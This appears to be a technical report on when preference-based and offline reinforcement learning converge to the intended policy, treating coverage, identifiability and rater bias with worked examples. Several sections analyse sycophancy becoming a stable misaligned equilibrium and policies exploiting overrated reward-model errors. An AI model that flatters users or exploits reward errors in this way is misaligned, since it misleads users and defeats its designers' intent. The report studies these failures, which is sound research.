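# Coverage, identifiability and unbiased evaluation: when learning from feedback reaches the intended policy

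## The intended policy and three conditions for reaching it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from scores on its actions. The score is the *reward*, and the rule that gives each possible action its probability is the *policy*. Often it isn't possible to let the program practise freely and score every attempt. For example, a hospital cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Offline reinforcement learning therefore uses a fixed record of past actions and their results. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses judgements about which of two results is better, and developers use it to turn a language model trained on raw text into an assistant.

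For both variants, the learned policy provably approaches the intended one as data accumulate if three conditions hold. The data have to include enough of the actions that matter (*coverage*), the feedback has to determine the reward well enough to fix the best policy (*identifiability*), and the evaluator's errors must not all be in the same direction (*unbiased evaluation*). When a condition fails, the learner can settle on a wrong policy, and more data of the same kind may not correct it. All three conditions follow from one short inequality.

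### From comparisons to a target policy

For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is a response y, so a policy π(y|x) is the probability of each response to each prompt. A response is a long sequence of small choices, but theorists usually treat it as a single action, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples to get the *reference policy*, π_ref. They sample pairs of responses from it and ask people which is better. They use these judgments to fit a reward model, a network that returns a number for any prompt and response. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its responses get high numbers.

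To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It posits a true reward r* and gives the probability that response a beats response b as

P(a beats b) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Disagreement among raters is therefore useful, because the size of the difference can be inferred only from how often they choose the worse response. If raters picked a over b every time, no finite difference would fit, a case that Song and colleagues exclude by assuming a bounded reward. The model also cannot represent cycles in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

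The learner does not simply maximise reward. Its objective, averaged over prompts, is

J(π) = E_π[r*(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses that π produces. The second part is the *KL penalty*. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, again over π's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when π ever gives a response that π_ref never gives. The number β > 0 sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give the practical reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. The same objective applies when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, although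 practical algorithms only approximate it in either case. Results about J therefore describe an ideal optimiser, and a real training run adds errors of its own.

J has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three lines. For one prompt, put both parts under the same average:

J(π) = E_π[r* − β log(π/π_ref)] = −β E_π[log(π / (π_ref e^(r*/β)))].

The expression π_ref e^(r*/β) is almost a policy, except that it does not add up to one over all responses. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

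π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Then J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π* is the unique maximiser, and this report calls it "the intended policy". It reweights the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

The derivation also shows that any other policy falls short of π* in J by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*), so the higher a policy's J, the closer it is to π* in this divergence. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes closeness to π* itself the goal, partly because a model with a high average reward can still have faults, such as having collapsed onto a few answers.

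### A prompt with three responses

Suppose a user writes a prompt that contains a mistaken belief, and the model has three possible responses. H is honest and corrects the mistake, S flatters the user and goes along with the mistake, and U is something rare and bad. Let β = 1.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Reference × e^reward | Intended probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (honest) | 1 | 0.6 | 1.631 | 0.803 |
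| S (flattering) | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.197 |
| U (rare and bad) | −2 | 0.001 | 0.00014 | 0.00007 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.030, and dividing by Z gives the intended policy: about 0.80, 0.20 and 0.0001.

This policy still flatters the user one time in five. It is "intended" only in the sense that it maximises J, penalty included. A model that always answered H would get the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51, for a score of 0.49, compared with 0.60 for the untouched reference policy and 0.71 for π*. At a smaller β of 0.1, the intended policy is honest more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so the choice of β is part of the intention. A designer who dislikes the 20 per cent has chosen the wrong objective, which no theorem about learning can fix.

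### What a wrong reward costs

The learner never sees r*. It has an estimate r̂, and it finds the policy π̂ that maximises the same objective with r̂ in place of r*. Call that objective Ĵ. How much worse than π* is π̂, by the true measure J? Add and subtract Ĵ at both policies:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The opening bracket scores one policy, π*, under two rewards. The KL penalty is the same both times and drops out, which leaves E_π*[r* − r̂]. For the same reason the closing bracket is E_π̂[r̂ − r*]. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest Ĵ of all policies. Therefore

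J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

Song and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The left-hand part of the bound is how much the estimate *underrates* the intended policy's behavior, and the right-hand part is how much it *overrates* the learner's final behavior. The bound is not tight, but the slack is known, because applying the exact solution to Ĵ shows that the middle bracket equals −β KL(π* ‖ π̂).

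The two kinds of error have very different effects in the example. If the comparisons never include U, the reward model still assigns it a reward, which could be 6 instead of −2. With the correct rewards for H and S, the learned policy then produces U 17 per cent of the time. The underrating part is practically zero, since π* almost never produces U, while the overrating part is 0.166 × 8 ≈ 1.33. The true loss is 1.15, which leaves the policy at −0.44, far below the 0.60 that the reference policy scored before any training. If the reward model is instead right about S and U but gives H a 0, it rates honesty and flattery equally. The learned policy still produces H roughly 60 per cent of the time and S roughly 40 per cent, and it loses 0.11.

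That asymmetry holds in general. If r̂ underrates some responses but overrates none, the overrating part of the loss cannot be positive, so the total loss is at most the amount by which r̂ underrates the intended policy's responses. *Pessimism*, the choice of the policy with the best lower bound on its value, is meant to make any errors underestimates, which cause less loss than overestimates.

The two parts can also be written as one sum over responses, Σ (r* − r̂)(π* − π̂). The bound in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) has this form, for a variant that takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction. An error in r̂ affects this sum only where the two policies differ. A constant error cancels out, so if r̂ is 5 too high for every response to a prompt, the sum is zero.

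### The conditions behind a small bound

At best, a reward model is accurate on average over its training data, but the inequality requires accuracy under π* and π̂. Coverage connects the two. Let μ be the distribution of responses in the data, and for a policy π, let C, a *concentrability coefficient*, be the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses. Then the average absolute error under π is at most C times the average absolute error under μ. If the data come from the reference policy of the example, C for the intended policy is 0.803/0.6 ≈ 1.34, so coverage is very good. C is about 166 for the policy that wrongly favored U and 1,000 for a policy that always answers U.

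The same data can cover π* very well and the learner's output, π̂, very badly. The underrating part of the bound needs data that cover π*, and the overrating part needs data that cover π̂, which is unknown before training. *Single-policy coverage* means a bounded ratio for one target policy, usually the intended one, and *global coverage* means a bounded ratio for every policy the learner could output. Global coverage takes a lot of data when some responses are rare. Only about two in every thousand pairs from the reference policy contain U, so a data set of 1,000 pairs has a 13 to 14 per cent chance of having no pair that contains it.

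Once coverage holds, bounding the policy's loss is routine. Song and colleagues start from an average squared error ε on the reference policy's data and derive a loss of order C√ε. A proof in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) also relates policy loss to reward error, then uses coverage to relate that error to the reference data. It uses the KL penalty to bound the loss by the *square* of the reward error, so halving a small error cuts the bound to a quarter. Better rates help only with errors that shrink, and the other two conditions concern errors that do not.

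Identifiability depends on the kind of feedback, not the amount. Rawat describes identification as whether the data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would have produced the same observations. Bradley–Terry comparisons fail a strict version of this test. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ by a constant for each prompt produce identical preferences, so no number of comparisons can separate them. But they also prove that two such rewards have the same best policy. The inequality requires only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, which comparisons provide.

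A slightly less informative signal is enough to make this harmless ambiguity damaging. Suppose a company shows each pair to a large panel and records only the majority's choice. It can tell from these records that H beats S and S beats U, but not by how much. Rewards of 1, 0 and −2 for H, S and U fit the records, but so do rewards of 0.1, 0 and −2, under which the best policy is honest 62 per cent of the time instead of 80. More votes would not settle which of the two policies is right, even though every response is well covered and every vote is sincere.

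The third condition, unbiased evaluation, still allows raters to make mistakes. In the example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will pick the flattering response over the honest one in 27 per cent of comparisons, and a learner that accounts for this recovers the true difference of 1 from the observed rate. Evaluation is biased when the rate differs from what the model predicts under the true rewards. If raters enjoy flattery so much that S beats H in 73 per cent of comparisons, the data cover both responses and determine the difference between them precisely, but at −1 instead of +1. With U still rated correctly relative to H, the learner converges on a policy that flatters 64 per cent of the time and has a true score of 0.23, again below the reference policy. The error r̂ − r* converges to a nonzero value, and collecting more of the same comparisons only reduces the uncertainty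 around the wrong estimate.

### How a wrong policy persists

Every learner with finite data has a somewhat wrong policy, which further learning usually corrects. A *misaligned equilibrium*, by contrast, is a policy other than the intended one that continued learning from the same kind of feedback does not correct. Such a policy can persist in at least three ways.

The data may contain no evidence against an error. The inflated reward for response U survives as long as no comparison involves U. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, U eventually appears, raters reject it, and the error shrinks, so the error reflects slow learning rather than an equilibrium. But if they come from another model that never produces U, or from a fixed archive without U, the learner can keep producing U indefinitely while fitting its data perfectly. The majority votes are a second case, in which the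 data lack evidence about margins rather than about a response.

The data may instead favour the wrong policy, as with the raters who enjoy flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this case for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, which rules out thin data and a poor algorithm as causes. A systematic bias in the raters' choices then passes into the learned reward, and maximising that reward amplifies the bias. They also had a model write both agreeing and correcting answers to questions in which the user suggests something incorrect, and scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. On most prompts, however, the reward favoured the correcting answers, so the direction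 of the bias needs to be measured case by case.

The last possibility is that the learner's own behaviour can produce the data that favour it, which requires the policy to influence what feedback comes in. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model a learner that can represent only a limited set of explanations for its feedback, for instance explanations that do not distinguish approval from accuracy. The learner adopts whichever explanation best fits the data from its own past actions, then acts as well as it can given that explanation. A sycophantic policy is stable if, within that limited set, the best explanation of the feedback it receives is a world in which sycophancy is the right thing to do. Biased raters would mislead a learner whatever it did, but here feedback on honest answers might well have led to a different explanation and a better policy. The learner does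 not collect that feedback once it stops giving honest answers.

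## Learning from a fixed record of actions and rewards

A learner in offline reinforcement learning can't collect missing feedback because its record is fixed, whereas a sycophantic policy could in principle do so by going back to honest answers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) names adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as applications. Their environments all include people, who are hard to simulate.

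Learning from a fixed record is easier in one respect than learning from comparisons, because the record contains the rewards and the learner does not have to infer them from choices. If the record also contains everything that influenced the past decisions, coverage is the only one of the three conditions that can still fail.

### Coverage when actions have consequences

The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The value J(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is below 1. Most of this theory has no KL penalty, so here π* is the policy with the highest J. The policy that produced the record is the *behaviour policy*, π_b.

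With a single choice, coverage is a matter of comparing action probabilities. With a sequence of choices, a policy also determines which states it gets into. Its *occupancy measure*,

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

is the discounted share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s. The concentrability coefficient C_π is then the largest ratio d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a), where μ is the distribution of state–action pairs in the record.

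Small differences in action probabilities can compound into a very large coefficient. Suppose that each month doctors are equally likely to keep a patient on a drug or stop it, and that the policy of interest always continues it. The policy is only twice as likely as the doctors to continue in any given month, but the doctors keep just one patient in 1,024 on the drug for ten months in a row, so the record contains very little data on what happens to such patients afterwards. If past treatment had no effect on a patient's condition, all these histories would lead to the same state and the coefficient would stay at 2. The amount of data needed for a policy therefore depends on whether different histories lead to the same states.

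### Scoring a policy without running it

Before choosing a policy one would like to know how good a given policy is. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and the classic method is importance weighting. For each recorded sequence of H steps, multiply the total reward by

π(a_1|s_1)/π_b(a_1|s_1) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/π_b(a_H|s_H),

and average the results over the record. The weight converts the probability of the sequence under π_b into its probability under π, so the average is an unbiased estimate of J(π). This requires that π_b sometimes takes every action that π might take. If it never does, the sequences that contain the missing action are absent from the record, and the estimate counts their rewards as zero.

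An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. Jiang and Xie consider a problem with one state and two actions, where π_b chooses between the actions by tossing a coin and π always takes the same one. With 20 steps, a sequence that agrees with π throughout gets a weight of about a million, and every other sequence gets zero. A record of 10,000 sequences has a 1 per cent chance of containing one that agrees, so the estimate is nearly always zero and occasionally enormous. Yet each action occurs about 100,000 times in that record, which is enough to learn its reward. The bound on the weights grows exponentially with the number of steps, which Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon.

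Rawat points out a second requirement for reading such an estimate causally, *sequential exchangeability*, which in practice means that no unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and the outcomes. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and the doctors see this but do not record it. The drug raises recovery from 20 to 40 per cent among severe cases and from 80 to 90 per cent among mild ones. The doctors give it to 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild. In the record, 45 per cent of treated patients recover and 74 per cent of untreated ones do, and importance weighting reproduces these figures. The true figures are 65 per cent if everyone gets the drug and 50 per cent if nobody does. Coverage by the recorded variables is excellent because both actions are common, but a larger record would not correct these estimates.

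Choosing the policy with the highest estimate introduces bias, even when every estimate is unbiased. The expected maximum of several estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations, because the chosen policy tends to be one whose estimate happened to be high. Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 0.5, and each is estimated from 100 separate outcomes that are either 0 or 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.58. Scoring the chosen policy again on data not used in the selection removes the bias from its score, but doesn't correct a poor choice. Estimates for poorly covered policies vary the most, so these policies are chosen more often than their true values justify.

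### Why greedy methods needed every policy covered

A learner can avoid multiplying weights over whole sequences by estimating a *value function*, Q^π(s,a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following π. Q^π satisfies the Bellman equation, meaning that the current value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value at the next step. The Bellman error of a candidate function f at a given state and action is the amount by which f violates this equation there. Jiang and Xie show that using f to estimate J(π) gives an error of exactly 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error under d^π.

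The learner can make the Bellman error small on the record, and C_π limits how much larger it can be under d^π. For a finite class F of candidate functions that meets a condition discussed below, the resulting bound on the evaluation error is of order

V_max/(1 − γ) × √(C_π log(|F|/δ)/n),

where V_max is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded steps and 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds. In the coin-toss problem with one state, C_π is only 2, so the exponential factor has disappeared.

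A greedy learner computes an estimate f of the best policy's value function, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Its loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two average Bellman errors. The first is how far f falls below its Bellman backup under the occupancy of π*, and the second is how far f exceeds its backup under the occupancy of the greedy policy. This bound is the sequential version of the two-term inequality for a wrong reward. Keeping both terms small again requires data that cover π* and the learned policy, which is unknown in advance.

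In the line of analysis that Jiang and Xie describe, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) and Chen and Jiang (2019) dealt with this by assuming a bounded coefficient for every policy that the learner could output. This assumption, called global coverage, can be impossible to satisfy. If each of ten binary choices leads to a new branch of a tree, there are 1,024 paths, and in any record at least one of them has a share of no more than 1/1,024. With 30 choices there are about a billion paths. Special structure can help. In a *low-rank* process, where d hidden features determine the transitions, some record always exists for which the worst coefficient is at most d times the number of actions, although the record actually collected may be a different one.

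### Pessimism

The greedy rule can fail even with only two actions, usually called arms after the levers of slot machines. In this example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the record has 1,000 pulls of arm 1 with an average reward of 0.7 and one pull of arm 2 with a reward of 1. The greedy rule picks arm 2 because its average is higher. If arm 2 actually gives a reward of 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, choosing it loses about 0.4 per pull compared with arm 1.

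The pessimistic alternative is to rank the arms by a *lower confidence bound*, a figure that the true mean very probably exceeds. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, subtract from each arm's average the penalty

√(log(2K/δ)/(2n)),

where K is the number of arms and n is how often the record contains the arm in question. An arm that never occurs gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. With K = 2 and δ = 0.05 the penalties are about 0.05 for arm 1 and 1.48 for arm 2. The lower bounds are 0.65 and −0.48, and the rule picks arm 1.

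The proof that this works takes one line. Write R(a) for the true mean of arm a, R⁻(a) for its lower bound, a* for the best arm and â for the chosen one. If all the bounds hold, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*),

because â has the highest lower bound. As with a reward model that never overrates, only the underestimate of the best arm counts, so the record no longer has to cover the other arms.

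In the example, if arm 1 is best, the loss is at most twice its penalty, or about 0.09. If arm 2 is best, the same argument gives no useful bound, and the rule chooses the wrong arm. Arm 2 would need about 36 pulls with an average reward of 0.9 for its lower bound to exceed arm 1's. Pessimism extracts no more information from the record, but it only requires the record to cover one good policy, whereas greedy methods require it to cover every policy.

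For sequential problems with few enough states to count visits, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a similar penalty at every step when calculating values backwards from later states to earlier ones. When there are too many states for this, the learner can keep every value function that fits the record about as well as noise allows, score each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score. Jiang and Xie prove that the chosen policy's loss relative to any comparison policy then depends on the coefficient of only that comparison policy. However, finding the lowest value is a hard optimisation problem with neural networks, and they note that the guarantee does not hold for the practical shortcuts.

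### How fast, and against whom

Let C* be the coefficient of the best policy, N the size of the record and S the number of states. In a contextual bandit, there are several situations, and the learner makes only one choice in each. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the following bounds on the expected loss, up to constants and logarithms.

| Problem | Loss of the pessimistic rule, at most | Worst-case loss of any method, at least |
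|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Contextual bandit, S ≥ 2 | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N |
| Markov decision process | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

For contextual bandits the bounds match, so no method can do much better in the worst case. The bounds also connect offline learning to imitation. When C* = 1, the record comes entirely from the best policy, the square-root term vanishes, and the loss falls like 1/N. The remaining loss comes from the chance that some situation never occurred in the record. As C* grows, the rate slows to 1/√N, so halving the loss takes four times the data. The pessimistic rule achieves both rates without needing C* as an input.

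Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single setting of the penalty is optimal both for bandits with C* below 2 and for those with larger C*. When C* is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the record, so choosing the most frequent arm fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in N. But copying the most frequent action works poorly in general. For every C* between 1 and 2, they construct a problem with several situations in which it loses at least C* − 1 even with unlimited data.

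For full Markov decision processes, they also prove a 1/N rate for the pessimistic rule when C* is within about 1/N of 1. For values somewhat above that, the upper and lower bounds differ. They conjecture that the rule is optimal there too. The bounds also differ in how they depend on the horizon. At γ = 0.99, this difference amounts to a factor of 10,000 in the amount of data, which they think a sharper penalty would remove.

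An infinite C* means that the best policy does something the record never shows, so no guarantee against π* is possible in general. The lower bound for bandits is capped at a constant and does not shrink as N grows while C* exceeds N, which an infinite C* always does. The pessimistic rule still provably does nearly as well as any policy the record does cover, whether or not that policy is optimal. Rashidinejad and colleagues also remark that π* may spend a small part of its time outside the record if the guarantee allows an additional loss that depends on the size of that part. An infinite C* can therefore matter a great deal or very little, depending on how much of the good behaviour is missing from the record.

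### When coverage is not enough

With only a few states, a covered record eventually determines the value of every covered action. Real problems have far too many states for that, so the learner has to choose a function from some class F and rely on it to generalise. *Realisability*, the condition that F contains the right answer, is enough for ordinary prediction but not for reinforcement learning, where the learner has no correct values to fit. It instead fits the Bellman equation, using its own previous guess as part of the target.

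Repeated fitting can diverge, as in a two-state example of the kind that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy made famous in 1996. State A always leads to state B, B always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The learner represents the values of A and B as w and 2w, so w = 0 gives the correct values. The record contains both states equally often. In each round, the target for both states is γ × 2w, and the least-squares fit gives a new guess of 1.2γw. At γ = 0.95, each round multiplies the guess by 1.14, so after 20 rounds it is nearly 14 times its starting value. This happens even though the data are unlimited, the class contains the right answer, and the coverage coefficient starting from A is only 1.9.

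This particular failure comes from the iterative algorithm, since solving w = 1.2γw directly gives w = 0. Jiang and Xie discuss a family of methods that does something similar for linear functions. The iterative method would also work if F satisfied *Bellman completeness*, meaning that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in F gives another function in F. The evaluation bound above relies on this condition. It fails here because the targets for A and B are equal, while every function in F gives B twice the value of A. Completeness is awkward to assume because enlarging F can break it. If a prediction model underfits, a bigger one can be expected to get closer to the truth, but a bigger class of value functions includes new functions whose targets may lie outside the class.

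Chen and Jiang conjectured that no method could succeed with only realisability and a bounded coefficient, without completeness. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved a hardness result for linear functions, though Jiang and Xie observe that the negative results of that period used different and often weaker assumptions about the data. According to Jiang and Xie, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that no method can accurately evaluate a policy from a feasible amount of data under these two assumptions alone. Foster and colleagues trace the difficulty to what they call over-coverage, in which the record also contains states that the policies of interest would not reach. They also find that the gap between learning offline and learning by interaction can be arbitrarily large, even when the linear functions have a small, fixed number of features.

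These worst-case theorems rule out any general argument that a well-covered record and a sufficiently rich network are enough, though they do not show that a given hospital or recommender will fail. The same problem affects checking results. If an analyst has two candidate value functions and one is exactly right, the usual offline methods cannot identify it without further assumptions, whereas held-out data would be enough to do so in a prediction problem. One method, BVFT, can identify it by grouping state-action pairs to which both candidates give similar values, but it needs a more complicated form of coverage.

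The learner can avoid assuming completeness if it also has a class of functions that contains the density ratio d^π/μ. It can then look for a value function whose Bellman error averages to zero under every weighting in that class, including the true ratio. Because the errors are not squared in this average, observed transitions give an unbiased estimate of it. Jiang and Xie show that realisability of the value function and the ratio then suffices for evaluation. Zhan and colleagues (2022) obtained a guarantee for choosing a policy from realisability assumptions of this kind, with a record that need only cover one good policy. The drawback is that the designer must now find good classes for two unknown functions, and usually has little intuition about what a density ratio looks like.

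### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty in the objective can speed up offline learning. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves that, in a finite Markov decision process with H steps, a number of samples proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the loss to at most ε. Theory without the penalty typically gives 1/ε². The faster rate holds even for an algorithm without pessimism, but the bound for that algorithm contains the factor e^(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10¹³ when β = 1 and H = 5. A factor this large makes the guarantee useless, though the theorem does not prove that the algorithm needs that much data. Adding pessimism removes the factor and keeps the rate.

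The penalty also affects coverage. Under it, π* and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses, so C* is finite if π_ref generated the record, as Hao and colleagues note. C* can still be large. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, π* can make a rare good response up to about 22,000 times as likely as π_ref does, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

If another policy generated the record, the coefficient can be infinite just because the record lacks a response that the intended policy very rarely produces. In the example with the honest, flattering and bad responses, the intended policy produces the bad one about 7 times in 100,000. A record that never contains the bad response has an infinite coefficient, even though it covers almost everything the intended policy does. The allowance for a small uncovered part therefore matters in practice here.

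### Where the greedy learner settles

Whether more data corrects a greedy learner depends on how often the behaviour policy takes the actions that the learner overrates. In the two-armed example, suppose the behaviour policy pulls arm 2 once in every 1,001 pulls. A record a hundred times as long will contain about 100 pulls of arm 2. Their average reward will be close to 0.3, so the greedy rule will eventually switch to arm 1, the better arm.

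The greedy rule may never recover if new actions keep arriving. Imagine a recommender that shows a proven item 90 per cent of the time, with a click rate of 0.5, and gives the remaining displays to new items, each shown once and each with a true click rate of 0.25. After 1,000 displays, about 25 new items have one click in one display, and the greedy rule picks one of them over the proven item. After 100,000 displays there are about 2,500 such items, and the rule still picks one of them. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove more generally that, for every record size from 500 upwards and every loss below 0.3, there is a bandit problem in which the greedy rule loses at least that much on average, although the best arm makes up more than 90 per cent of the data. The problem can be different for each record size, so the theorem is consistent with the eventual recovery in the two-armed example.

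Actions that the behaviour policy never takes cause a worse problem. Suppose a clinic has only ever prescribed doses 1 and 2 of a drug, with average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. The true rewards of doses 3 and 4 are 0.7 and 0.1. The learner can represent any curve, but it chooses the simplest one that fits the data, a straight line. The line predicts a reward of 1.0 for dose 4, so a greedy learner prescribes dose 4 and gets 0.1. Another million patients from the same clinic would make the line more precise but would not change its slope. A pessimistic learner that penalises unrecorded doses chooses dose 2 and gets 0.6, the best reward that the record can support. Neither learner will discover that dose 3 is best unless someone tries it.

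## Fitting a reward model to comparisons and optimising it

The clinic knows how well doses 1 and 2 worked, but a company that trains a language model on comparisons knows only which of two responses a rater preferred. It therefore has to fit a reward model before it can optimise the policy. We assume for now that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so their mistakes average out. A wrong policy can then come only from which pairs the raters saw and how many.

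### The estimate and its error

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the case where the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

r_θ(x,y) = θ · φ(x,y).

Here φ(x,y) is a list of d numbers that describe the response, and θ is the list of weights to learn. For a language model, φ usually consists of the numbers that the pretrained network computes just before its last layer. For each compared pair, let z be the features of the winner minus the features of the loser. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater makes this choice with probability σ(θ · z). The *maximum-likelihood estimate* θ̂ is the θ that makes the observed choices most probable, so it minimises

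−[log σ(θ · z_1) + … + log σ(θ · z_n)]

over all θ up to some maximum length B, which keeps every reward finite.

Zhu and colleagues measure the error of θ̂ in a norm that depends on the data. Let Σ_D be the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which is the average of z zᵀ over the n pairs. Then

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ = √(average of ((θ̂ − θ*) · z)² over the compared pairs),

which is the typical mistake in the predicted reward difference for a pair in the data. With probability 1 − δ, and leaving aside constants and a small regularisation term, this error is at most

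√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

The number γ is the slope of σ at the largest reward difference the class allows. If rewards can differ by at most 1, 1/γ is about 5, but if they can differ by as much as 8, it is nearly 3,000, because raters almost never disagree about responses whose rewards are that far apart.

Some companies ask raters to rank K responses and then split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges either way, although it is more precise in large samples when fitted with the likelihood of the whole ranking.

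### Directions that no pair compares

The norm is zero for some errors. Suppose a response has two features, length and accuracy, each 0 or 1, and every pair in the data consists of a long accurate response and a short inaccurate one. Raters care only about accuracy, so θ* = (0, 1). But weights of (1, 0), which reward only length, predict exactly the same choices. So do weights of (2, −1), which give a long inaccurate response the highest reward. Both sets of weights differ from θ* by multiples of u = (1, −1), and u · z = 0 for every pair.

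Such a direction is uncovered because ‖u‖_Σ = 0, so no pair in the data differs along it. It is also unidentified because, for any number c, θ* and θ* + cu give the same probability to every possible set of choices, so even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't distinguish them. The data contain long and short responses, and accurate and inaccurate ones, but no pair that differs in one feature without a matching difference in the other.

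If each response has its own reward, with no shared features, one can check for this problem by drawing a graph with a line between any two responses that raters compared. Zhu and colleagues point out that the data determine all the reward differences when the graph is connected. A constant added to every reward remains undetermined, but this is harmless. If raters compare English answers only with English ones and French answers only with French ones, the graph has two parts, and the data don't show whether the best French answer is better than the worst English one.

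### A small error and a bad policy

A direction that raters compare only once can be almost as damaging. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions and true weights of −1 and 0.1. Raters compare actions 1 and 2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 in the remaining one. Action 2's true reward is 1 lower than action 3's, so it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If action 2 wins, the likelihood keeps increasing with the first weight, so the estimate of that weight rises until it reaches the limit on θ. With the limit that Zhu and colleagues use, the estimate is about 1.36 when n is large.

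| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if action 2 beats action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The greedy policy now chooses action 1 and loses 1.0 compared with action 4. Yet the estimate's error in the covariance norm is small. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one of the n comparisons depends on it, so it adds 2.36/√n to the error, or about 0.024 at n = 10,000. As n grows, the error in this norm goes to zero, but the chance of choosing a bad action stays at about 27 per cent. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's average loss is at least 0.1 at every sample size.

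So a low error on the training distribution guarantees a low loss only if the optimised policy stays close to that distribution. Zhu and colleagues connect their result to the finding by Gao and colleagues (2022) that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a learned reward model.

The same thing can happen with the honest response H, the flattering response S and the bad response U. If we draw 500 pairs from the reference policy, which gives U a probability of 0.001, raters will compare H with S about 240 times. That is enough to estimate the difference in their rewards to within about 0.15. U will appear in about one pair, where it has about an 8 per cent chance of winning. If it wins its only comparison, its estimated reward rises to the highest value the model class allows.

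Suppose the cap is 8, on a scale where S gets 0 and H gets 1. With β = 1, U's share of the optimised policy is

0.001 × e⁸ / (1.631 + 0.399 + 0.001 × e⁸) ≈ 2.98 / 5.01 ≈ 0.59.

The policy therefore produces the bad response about 60 per cent of the time. Its average true reward is −0.86. With the KL penalty included, its score is −4.34, compared with 0.71 for the intended policy. The share of bad responses depends heavily on the cap, and would be under 3 per cent with a cap of 4 and nearly 99 per cent with a cap of 12.

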